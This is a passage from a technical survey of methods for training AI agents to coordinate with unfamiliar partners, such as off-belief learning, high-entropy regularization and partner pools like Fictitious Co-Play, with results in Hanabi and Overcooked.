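| IPPO + Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Each agent learned its own set of transformations, so the high score does not depend on a shared list. Other-Play with the colour permutations scored much lower here than the 15.32 it had reached with SAD, which shows how much its benefit depends on the underlying algorithm.

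The results in Overcooked were much weaker. In one kitchen of the newer version, the learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank by about 144 points, about 135 of them because agents did worse with their own training partners.

Muglich and colleagues describe a trade-off that may be relevant here. Other-Play is just self-play if it uses no relabellings, but an agent trained with every possible transformation would have mostly useless partners and learn the best response to random play. A good set of transformations has to produce partners that are varied and still competent, and the learned ones are only approximate.

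The method also requires a lot of compute, since each of the 64 candidate transformations in Hanabi took 2.25 billion training steps. The outcome depends heavily on which self-play policies the search starts from. Because the method considers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, it can't reconcile "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game. Such scores are also possible without symmetries. Benintendi and colleagues credit the best cross-play result between Hanabi training runs to ordinary IPPO with an unusually large reward for acting randomly.

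## Compatible agents without varied partners

A common way to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners is to train them with a partner pool, a set of frozen policies that behave differently from one another. Building a pool takes many extra training runs, and it may still not include a policy similar to the partners the agent will meet. Three other methods reach high cross-play scores without a pool. Off-belief learning changes how agents interpret each other's past actions, high entropy regularization rewards them for acting more randomly during training, and cross-environment cooperation changes the environment from one training game to the next.

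### Off-belief learning

The literal content of a Hanabi hint is true whatever the partner's habits are, but anything else a player infers from the hint depends on those habits. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call the literal content grounded information. Their algorithm restricts agents to this information and then adds conventions in a controlled way.

The algorithm starts from a fixed base policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy $\pi_1$. At every turn, the agent interprets all past actions as if $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. A random player's choices don't depend on what it sees, so the agent learns nothing from them beyond the literal content of a hint. Private signals can't develop, because the receiver ignores them and the sender gains nothing by sending them. Agents still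 learn to give informative hints, since they expect their partner to make good use of the literal content.

Formally, player $i$ knows only its own history $\tau^i$, which is compatible with many full histories $\tau$ of the game. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ is the probability of each full history if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. The value of the player's position is then

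$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected future reward if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from $\tau$ onwards. If $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$ is the corresponding value of taking action $a$ first, the new policy is

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)},$$

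where the temperature $T > 0$ sets the amount of randomness.

For a given $\pi_0$ and $T$, these equations have exactly one solution, which you can find by working backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, an action's value depends only on the reward and the belief, and $\pi_0$ fixes the belief. These values determine $\pi_1$ on the last turn, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, the belief instead depends on the policy that the agents are still learning, so a signal and its interpretation can reinforce each other, and separate runs can settle on different codes.

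The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If two players choose between two actions simultaneously and must match, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can meet this requirement by ordering the moves and hiding the first from the second player, but the order may affect the resulting policy.

### The cat/dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. The payoffs below are the ones Forkel and colleagues later used. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. She can signal "on" or "off" with a light without losing points, give up 3 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can either end it for a reward of 1 point or name the pet, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

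Self-play agents use the light because it lets Bob name the pet without losing any points. A pair that trained together scores 10, but a pair that trained separately scores −10 if "on" means "cat" to Alice and "dog" to Bob. Revealing the pet scores 10 − 3 = 7 with any sensible partner.

Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had chosen it at random. Naming a pet would then score 0 on average, so he ends the game for 1 point instead. Alice can therefore expect 1 point from using the light, 1 from ending the game herself and 7 from revealing the pet. In the original version, revealing the pet subtracted 5 points, and all ten agents that Hu and colleagues trained with off-belief learning scored 5, both with their own partners and with each other.

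Training a best response to a random partner doesn't lead to this solution. The agent is trained for a partner whose future actions are random too, so it gains nothing by giving up reward to show Bob the pet. Agents trained this way ended the game instead.

### Adding levels in Hanabi

Exact beliefs are impractical to compute in Hanabi, so the program approximates them:

1. It plays many games with $\pi_0$ and trains a network to predict a player's own hand from that player's history.
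2. While training $\pi_1$, it draws a hand from this network at each turn and substitutes it for the player's real one.
3. It applies the player's move to this imagined game, lets the partner respond with $\pi_1$, and uses the result to update the estimated value of the move. The real game continues separately.

The resulting agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so a team can score almost 21 in Hanabi without any conventions. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards they played.

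The researchers then repeated the process with this level 1 policy as the new base policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past actions were sensible, so it can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner knows of a problem. This brings conventions back, but separate runs should arrive at the same ones because each level builds on the one below.

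Hu and colleagues also tested the agents with three partners trained by other methods. One is an Other-Play agent that hints ranks to mark playable cards. Another mostly uses colour hints for this, because it received extra reward for them early in training. The third imitates human play from an online game site. The Other-Play agents in the table used the same network and auxiliary task as the off-belief agents.

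| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank agent | With colour agent | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play's high score with the rank agent can't be fairly compared with the other scores, because the rank agent came from one of the same five Other-Play runs. With the other two partners, off-belief learning did much better than Other-Play at every level. Its score with the rank agent peaked at level 2, so more levels don't help with every new partner. Even the best score with the human imitator was 7 points below the cross-play score.

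Different runs produce slightly different policies, though in theory they should all produce the same one. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues traced part of this variation to the network that predicts hands. It learns from games played by the base policy, but the program then uses it in games played by the new policy. The mismatch is worst at level 1, where the base policy scores close to zero and the new one scores about 20.

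Their first remedy also trains this network on positions that the new policy reaches, while still assuming that the base policy made the past moves. They tested it in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and no check for impossible hands. There the original network produced a possible hand on only 83% of turns, and level 1 agents scored 16.71 in cross-play. With the remedy, the network produced a possible hand on over 99.5% of turns, and the cross-play score rose to 21.15.

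The second remedy trains each policy partly in games with the levels directly above and below it. In standard Hanabi, cross-play scores for ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. Agents trained with varied partners from neighbouring levels, and with a hand predictor trained on the same games, reached 24.30. The few other policies they met in training all came from the same hierarchy, and nobody had to design a varied pool.

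All these cross-play scores come from agents that share one implementation. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents from different implementations work well together, but they leave open whether the same is true of agents trained with off-belief learning.

### High entropy regularization

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices. For action probabilities $\pi(a)$ it is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training algorithms, including IPPO, add a small reward for entropy, scaled by an entropy coefficient $\alpha$, so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger $\alpha$ than usual can make separately trained agents compatible.

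Their theorem concerns training that follows

$$\nabla^{\alpha}_{\theta} J(\pi_\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{Ent}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $J$ is the self-play score and $\gamma$ is a discount on later steps. The first term improves the score, and the second makes the policy more random in the situations it reaches.

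For every Dec-POMDP there is a finite threshold $\alpha'$ such that, for any $\alpha > \alpha'$, this expression is zero for exactly one policy. That policy respects all the game's symmetries, and training reaches it from any starting point. The result assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each action in each possible history, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

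The proof starts from the case where only entropy counts. The only policy with a zero gradient is then the one that chooses uniformly at random. Giving the game's reward a small weight shifts this policy slightly but doesn't create a second one, and the entropy term draws every other policy towards it. A symmetry turns any zero-gradient policy into a zero-gradient policy. As there is only one, every symmetry must leave it unchanged.

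Real training takes steps of finite size and uses noisy gradient estimates. An earlier version of the paper claimed that such training also converges to the same policy, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. They still conjecture that it is true.

The theorem also fails for a closely related objective that maximizes the total entropy over the whole game. Suppose players in the three-action game who score 2 get a second round with ten actions that have no effect. An agent can then gain more entropy by reaching the second round, so a larger coefficient gives it more reason to settle on one of the first two actions.

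A policy trained with a high coefficient may act almost at random, so after training the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, a step they call greedification. At the zero-gradient point, an action's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is its expected future reward. The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest expected reward, even if it is only slightly more probable than the rest. But $Q$ is calculated for a partner that keeps acting as randomly as it did in training, so the agent can choose badly once its partner is greedy too.

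The cat/dog game shows both outcomes. With $\alpha = 8.1$, the formula implies that if Bob sees the pet, he names it correctly about 71% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and otherwise ends the game. Letting him see it is worth about 6.7 points before the deduction for revealing. If that deduction is 3 points, Alice can expect 3.7 points from revealing, more than the 1 point for ending the game. Revealing becomes her most probable action, and after greedification the pair scores 7.

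If revealing the pet subtracts 8 from the score, the same calculation gives −1.3, so Alice ends the game. The pair scores 1, but would score 2 if Alice revealed the pet and Bob always named the pet he saw. At lower coefficients the agents return to private light signals, so no coefficient leads to the best symmetric solution. Off-belief learning with a low temperature would find that solution, because Alice can then rely on Bob to respond well.

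Another failure can occur in a one-round game. Two players score 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. With a nearly random partner, the first two actions are worth about 1 each and the third about 0.67. The greedy policy therefore picks between the first two at random. Two players who follow it average 1.5, but they would score 2 if both always chose the third.

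### Results with high entropy

Forkel and colleagues trained ordinary IPPO agents in Hanabi with a low coefficient of 0.01 and a high one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players). They ran each setting four times, or five times with five players.

| Players | Self-play, low | Cross-play, low | Self-play, high | Cross-play, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
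| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the earlier record of 24.30 from off-team learning. A two-player run of the method took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning. The five-player score rose to 23.59 with a network that processes public and private information separately.

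The benefit for two players is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers trained another four agents with a coefficient of 0.01, apparently with the same settings, they averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. With more players, the difference between the coefficients is too large for such variation between groups of agents to explain easily.

High entropy alone was also not enough. Another setting, $\lambda$, controls how much training relies on the rewards the agent receives rather than on a network's predictions of them. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.8 cut the cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18, and lowering it to 0.5 cut the score to 7.94. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the predictions can favour one of several equivalent actions and so break the symmetry. Self-play scores stayed between 24.4 and 24.6,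 so tuning these settings by self-play alone would not have revealed the problem.

In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play after greedification kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1. The method failed in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must keep track of what their partner knows. There the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at coefficients too high for agents to learn to play well, and greedification helped little. A moderate increase may still be useful, since Wolski and colleagues got better results in Yokai with 0.05 than with 0.01 when training agents with Other-Play.

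Benintendi and colleagues argue that off-belief learning and high entropy, like Other-Play, suppress arbitrary conventions but don't give two players a way to decide which of several equally good cards to pick.

### Varying the environment

Another way to discourage narrow habits is to keep changing the place where agents practise. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by ordinary self-play in a very large number of Overcooked kitchens. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from a collection $\mathcal{M}$ and $S$ is the team's score, the agent maximizes

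$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right].$$

Cross-environment cooperation varies the kitchen rather than the partner, which is the reverse of training with a partner pool. The idea is that a fixed route through one kitchen won't work in the next, so the agent has to learn the task itself.

The kitchen generator starts with the walls of one of the five original layouts. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second set wherever there is room. It chooses the cooks' starting positions at random and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens, and it rejects any whose objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen.

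Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small grid world where two agents must go to different target squares. Self-play agents settle on who goes where and fail with new partners. Agents trained on random layouts reached a normalized score of 0.931, out of a possible 0.955, with new partners on a layout they had never seen. Adding a second pair of target squares, which raised the number of good plans from two to four, lowered the score on the fixed layout to 0.404. Agents trained with a partner pool on that same layout scored even lower (0.251), but the drop suggests that varied layouts only partly solve the problem of choosing among equivalent plans.

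In Overcooked, the researchers compared the method with self-play in a single kitchen and two methods designed for new partners, fictitious co-play and E3T. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of frozen self-play agents from different stages of training. E3T uses a training partner that acts partly at random instead of a pool, and trains a network to predict that partner's actions. All agents trained for 3 billion steps.

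Cross-environment agents had the highest average cross-play score of these methods in the five original kitchens, even though only the other agents had seen those kitchens in training. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero. Training the cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps in one original kitchen raised their score there but made them worse in new kitchens.

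Two details limit what this comparison shows about varied partners. The test kitchens had the same walls as the training kitchens, so only the positions of the objects were new. The IPPO and fictitious co-play agents also trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, a hundredth of the highest value that Forkel and colleagues found useful in Overcooked. Better-tuned self-play in one kitchen might have narrowed the gap.

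Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Cross-environment agents scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents more adaptable, more enjoyable and less frustrating than the others, and bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents' tendency to get out of the way lowers the score when the person is following a poor plan.

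Jha and colleagues also varied the kitchen and the partner together by adding E3T's partly random partner to cross-environment training. Agents trained this way averaged only 28 in cross-play in the original kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained on varied kitchens alone. They learned much more slowly, and the researchers think these agents would need larger networks and longer training.

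## Training one agent against a fixed pool of partners

Training with a partner pool has two stages. Researchers first produce the partner policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ and freeze them. They then train one new agent $\pi$ to score as high as possible on average across the pool:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

The program draws a partner at random from the pool for each training game, and the agent's input doesn't identify the partner. The agent usually has a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can adjust its play based on the partner's early moves. Adjusting takes time, so the agent may score lower with a given partner than a specialist trained only with that partner would.

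### Why freeze the partners

Strouse and colleagues freeze the partners so that the new agent learns to follow their lead. If the partners kept learning, they would adjust to the agent, which would then have less reason to adjust to them. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) add in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that a learning partner's behavior keeps changing, which makes training unstable, and that two agents that adapt to each other tend to develop joint habits that no new partner shares.

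Training a larger group together doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 agents play the lever game with one another, and slightly more of them pull lever 4 than any other lever. The rest gain by switching, because lever 4 now gives everyone the highest expected score. A second group may settle on lever 7 in the same way. Separate self-play runs don't influence each other, so a pool built from them keeps whatever differences arose by chance.

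### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known method of this kind is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. The name refers to fictitious self-play, which also uses past checkpoints. In Overcooked, it works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play for a billion steps each, changing only the random seed, and save a checkpoint every 10 million steps.
2. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the one that scores closest to half the final score, and the fully trained agent. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
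3. Freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it.

The different seeds and checkpoints are meant to provide partners that vary in convention and skill, respectively. The checkpoints require no extra training because every run passes through these skill levels anyway.

The researchers then removed the earlier checkpoints, leaving 32 fully trained partners. They also tried varying the partners' network architecture. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens with three kinds of held-out partner: a human proxy, a mixed group of self-play agents, and untrained networks that act roughly at random.

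| Training pool | Human proxy | Self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Without earlier checkpoints | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| With varied architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Varied architectures, no earlier checkpoints | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The drop from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners is unsurprising, because the full pool contains partners very similar to them. The drop from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human proxy is stronger evidence that checkpoints help with new partners, because neither pool contained a partner trained on human play. Varying the partners' architectures recovered some of the loss when the checkpoints were removed, but added nothing when they were present.

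With checkpoints included, the agent made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy when the pool came from four runs, 10.2 with 16 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Four runs with checkpoints did much better than 32 runs without them, so variety in skill mattered more here than variety between seeds. An unskilled partner leaves the kitchen in states that two competent cooks would never reach. The checkpoints may therefore help mainly by filling the gaps in coverage that Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked, and less by teaching the agent to recognise conventions.

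### How people rated the agents

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

Besides the Fictitious Co-Play agent, the participants played with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had trained together, and an agent trained with a model of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any of the others ($p < 0.001$ in each case). The human model was trained on little data, since the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between this model and the test proxy.

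People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. The preference was clear against the self-play agent ($p < 0.001$) but only just significant against the agent trained with the human model ($p = 0.047$). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred another agent. People clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model to the jointly trained agent, even though they made about as many deliveries with each, so preferences didn't simply follow the score.

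The agents' movements help explain these results. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite pot only 55.5% of the time, close to how people divided their work. The other agents strongly favoured a single pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more time moving than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it got stuck less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

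### Entropy, trajectories and random rewards

Fictitious Co-Play leaves it to chance whether two runs learn different strategies. Later methods reward the partners for being different. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) trains the partners together and adds a bonus for the entropy of their average policy $\bar{\pi} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi_k$. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, split this bonus into two parts:

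$$\mathcal{H}(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{H}(\pi_k) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K).$$

The first part of the bonus is the average randomness of the individual partners. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they disagree with one another. Only the second makes the pool more varied, but the bonus rewards both equally. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is an even split. Two partners that each toss a coin have the same average policy, so both pairs get the same bonus. Only the game's own reward discourages partners from acting randomly.

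MEP also changes the way partners are chosen in the second stage. It ranks them by the new agent's recent score with each and chooses the harder ones more often. With four partners, the simplest version uses the easiest in 10% of games and the hardest in 40%.

Trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi, rewards partners for playing games that look different from those of every other member of the pool. Simmons and colleagues report that agents trained with such a pool did better with new partners in Hanabi than self-play agents. But different trajectories can come from the same strategy. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who only carry onions but take different routes through the kitchen.

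A third approach, random reward shaping, gives each partner its own randomly chosen extra rewards during self-play. For example, a partner that gets a small extra reward for picking up plates may learn to leave the onions to others. Simmons and colleagues object that shaping rewards to force variety builds the designer's biases into the pool and produces artificial specialists rather than the variety found among people.

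### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues propose PopGen, a method that specifies the partners' strategies in words. A language model lists many possible playing styles for a game, such as a cook who only fills pots, and selects the best. It then writes each selected style as a short program. A second model checks recordings of the program playing against the description, and a third suggests corrections for the next attempt. An agent then trains with the finished programs as its pool of partners.

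The researchers compared pools in four games. In the first, two players score 2 if they both go to the same landmark out of four. In the others, they gather food together, hunt prey that may take two players to catch, or cook in Overcooked. Each game had four hand-written programs as test partners, which the language models never saw. The table gives each agent's score with the test partner it did worst with, averaged over five runs.

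| Training pool | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

Agents trained with self-play partners or by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with their worst partner in two of the four games. Agents trained with a pool built by penalising partners for scoring well together nearly matched the PopGen agents in the landmark game, with a score of 1.40, but did worse than them in the other games. The PopGen agents' Overcooked results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

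The zeros are weaker evidence against Fictitious Co-Play than they seem, because its pools here came from only four self-play runs instead of 32. In the landmark game, sets of four runs covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. Four runs choosing landmarks at random would cover about 2.7, and 32 would almost certainly cover all four. In Overcooked, the partners had not learned the whole task. This version of the game also rewards intermediate steps, and the self-play agents mostly fetched onions and filled pots. Serving made up 0% of their recorded actions. An agent trained with them therefore had little reason to fetch onions itself, and it failed with test partners that only serve.

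The comparison shows that a few well-chosen partners can replace many random ones. When the researchers varied the number of distinct PopGen partners in Overcooked, agents trained with one or two scored around zero with their worst test partner, and this worst-partner score rose sharply from three onwards. The researchers have not tested the agents with people.

### Partners with human limits

Simmons and colleagues based the variety among their training partners on differences in human perception and movement. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The simulated partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, need another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then must pause before acting again. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has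 its own delays and sensitivity, and learns to play as well as it can within those limits.

In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone, and the researchers compared their play with that of the simulated players on 22 features. The limits made simulated play more like human play, reducing its distance from the human group from 7.41 to 4.12. It was still easy to distinguish from human play, since two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart.

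The researchers then trained main-engine agents with different pools of 45 partners each. To compare two methods fairly, they tested both agents only with partners from procedures that neither had trained with. The agent trained with limited partners scored 4.0 points more than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 10.0, so neither was clearly better. The limited-partner agent was the only one that scored higher with other kinds of partner (266.6) than with its own kind (203.4). At least part of that difference arose because limited partners were the hardest for every agent to play with. The researchers had not yet run a planned study in which 100 people would play with the agents.

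### Making better use of the pool

A varied pool doesn't guarantee that the agent will adapt to each partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) that a single agent trained with many partners often learns one fixed way of playing that works tolerably with all of them. A single strategy is easier to learn than several strategies and a way to recognise which one to use.

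They show this in a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the answer. Each Alice has her own code for matching letters to numbers, so Bob could pass the first time he sees each letter and guess correctly from then on. But as the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them increasingly failed to adapt.

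The proposed remedy trains several specialists. The program first measures how similar two pairs of partners, $A$ and $B$, are by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{X_{AB} + X_{BA}}{X_{AA} + X_{BB}},$$

where $X_{AB}$ is the average score of the first player from $A$ with the second player from $B$. The program groups similar partners and trains one best response for each group. It also trains a network for each group to predict what a partner from that group intends to do next, such as pick up an onion, and one general network on all the groups. During a game, the agent compares these predictions and uses the specialist for the group whose network agrees best with the general one.

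In Overcooked, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven layouts when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Ni and colleagues also increased the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, which helped both methods, but the specialists more. The test partners came from the same kind of random reward shaping as the pool, so these results don't show how the method handles other kinds of partners.

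Another drawback of freezing the partners is that an agent trained only with partners whose habits are fixed learns to follow, even when the partner would have followed it to a better outcome. *ConventionPlay* addresses this by adding partners that can adapt within limits. It sorts self-play agents into conventions using their cross-play matrix, then trains each adaptive partner as a best response to agents from only some of the conventions. It freezes these partners too, but they still change their behaviour during a game. The final agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners and has to work out which kind it is playing with.

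The researchers tested this in a repeated matching game, a meeting game with six landmarks, and a manufacturing game called Task-Relay. The table gives normalized scores for the versions where every convention has a different value, with conventions found by the better of two methods.

| Game | Test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | With adaptive partners in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
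| Matching | Adaptive | 24.0 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 38.2 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 53.7 | 43.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 3.1 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 14.5 | 1.2 | 53.7 |

Across all tests of this kind, the researchers report a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. The loss comes from testing the partner. In the matching game, the new agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before accepting a fixed partner's choice, while most other agents accepted it within three. The largest gain was in Task-Relay, where two followers can each wait for the other to commit and get nothing done. When all conventions are equally good, an agent has less reason to lead, and the method offers little or no advantage in most of the games.

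### Varied partners that keep learning

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train with varied partners without a frozen pool. The program picks a state that came up earlier in training and penalises a partner for getting close to it. If the blocked state is a corridor, the partner has to learn another way round. Over time, the program less often blocks states that the task depends on, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate.

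A single partner policy learns to handle all these blocked states. The main agent trains at the same time, playing half its games with this partner and half with copies of itself. The main agent isn't told which state is blocked and doesn't receive the penalty. The table gives average cross-play scores between ten runs of each method. In the first task, four agents have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways.

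| Task | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 77 | 236 | 128 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the method's score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies of the agent itself, so the method needed both. It also scored highest in all five kitchens in a study with 40 people, who collided with its agent less often than with other agents. Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead.

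These results suggest that joint training is harmful mainly when all agents have the same reward. In the lever game, an agent gains by copying the majority. A partner that is penalized for taking the majority's route doesn't gain by copying, so it stays different even though it learns alongside the main agent.

### When varied partners did not help

The Other-Play researchers had first tried populations in Hanabi, without success. They trained two groups of four agents, pairing the members of each group at random while all of them learned. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own group and about 20 with the other group, which was lower than the 20.99 that the published self-play agent mentioned earlier had reached with agents from other seeds. The two groups also gave colour hints different meanings that depended on the particular colour. They could still play together because they seldom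 used such hints, but the researchers found the agents hard for people to play with.

The same team also tried a method closer to a frozen pool, starting from a random player and training a sequence of agents, each as a best response to all the earlier ones. After five levels and several days of training, the agents averaged 7.2 in self-play and 2.0 in cross-play, whereas ordinary methods reach 23 in self-play in less than 20 hours. The early partners were so weak that the later agents had little chance to learn good play.

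Neither experiment tested a large pool of skilled, separately trained partners, so they don't show that such a pool would fail in Hanabi. The trajectory diversity result suggests that such a pool can help. The two experiments do show that a pool needs both skill and variety, since the partners in the first were skilled but too similar, and those in the second weren't skilled enough.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) reports the other negative result. It uses the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC), in which two observers spot moving targets for two drones to catch. For each of the four positions, the researchers trained three agents with different learning algorithms and drew one at random for every game. All the agents kept learning, so this was a rotating group, not a frozen pool. LeRoy and Kolb compared this setup with ordinary independent learning (IPPO),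 in which each agent always has the same teammates.

When an unfamiliar agent took over one position, teams trained with rotating partners averaged 174.5 points and ordinary teams averaged 129.4. The standard deviations were 180 and 154, and LeRoy and Kolb conclude from the overlap between the two ranges, without a formal test, that the difference is not significant. With this much variation, reliably detecting a 45-point difference would take roughly 200 games per method, even ignoring differences between training runs. The study therefore leaves open whether rotation helps, although rotation needed three times as much training in total.

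LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners generalize well because their teammates keep changing as they learn, which stops them from relying on fixed habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same algorithm scored 990 in self-play and only 77 in cross-play on Kang and colleagues' four-destination task, and it also had large gaps between the two in several Overcooked kitchens. A simpler explanation is that HeMAC requires few conventions. The ordinary agents scored 125.1 with their usual teammates and 129.4 with an unfamiliar one, so training with varied partners had no gap to close.

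Where there is a gap, a pool can help only if the agent finds out in time what its partner is doing. A single round of the lever game gives it no chance to do so. Even if the pool contains partners for all nine of the better levers, the agent can only guess among them, for an expected score of 0.11. In Overcooked, a cook can watch everything its partner does, and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few seconds. In Hanabi, the team can lose a life over a misread hint, and a partner's code covers so many situations that a few turns reveal little of it. There are also many more possible codes than ways to move around a kitchen. Strouse and colleagues say that 32 runs were enough for Overcooked, but warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

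## Building diverse partners by penalising cross-play

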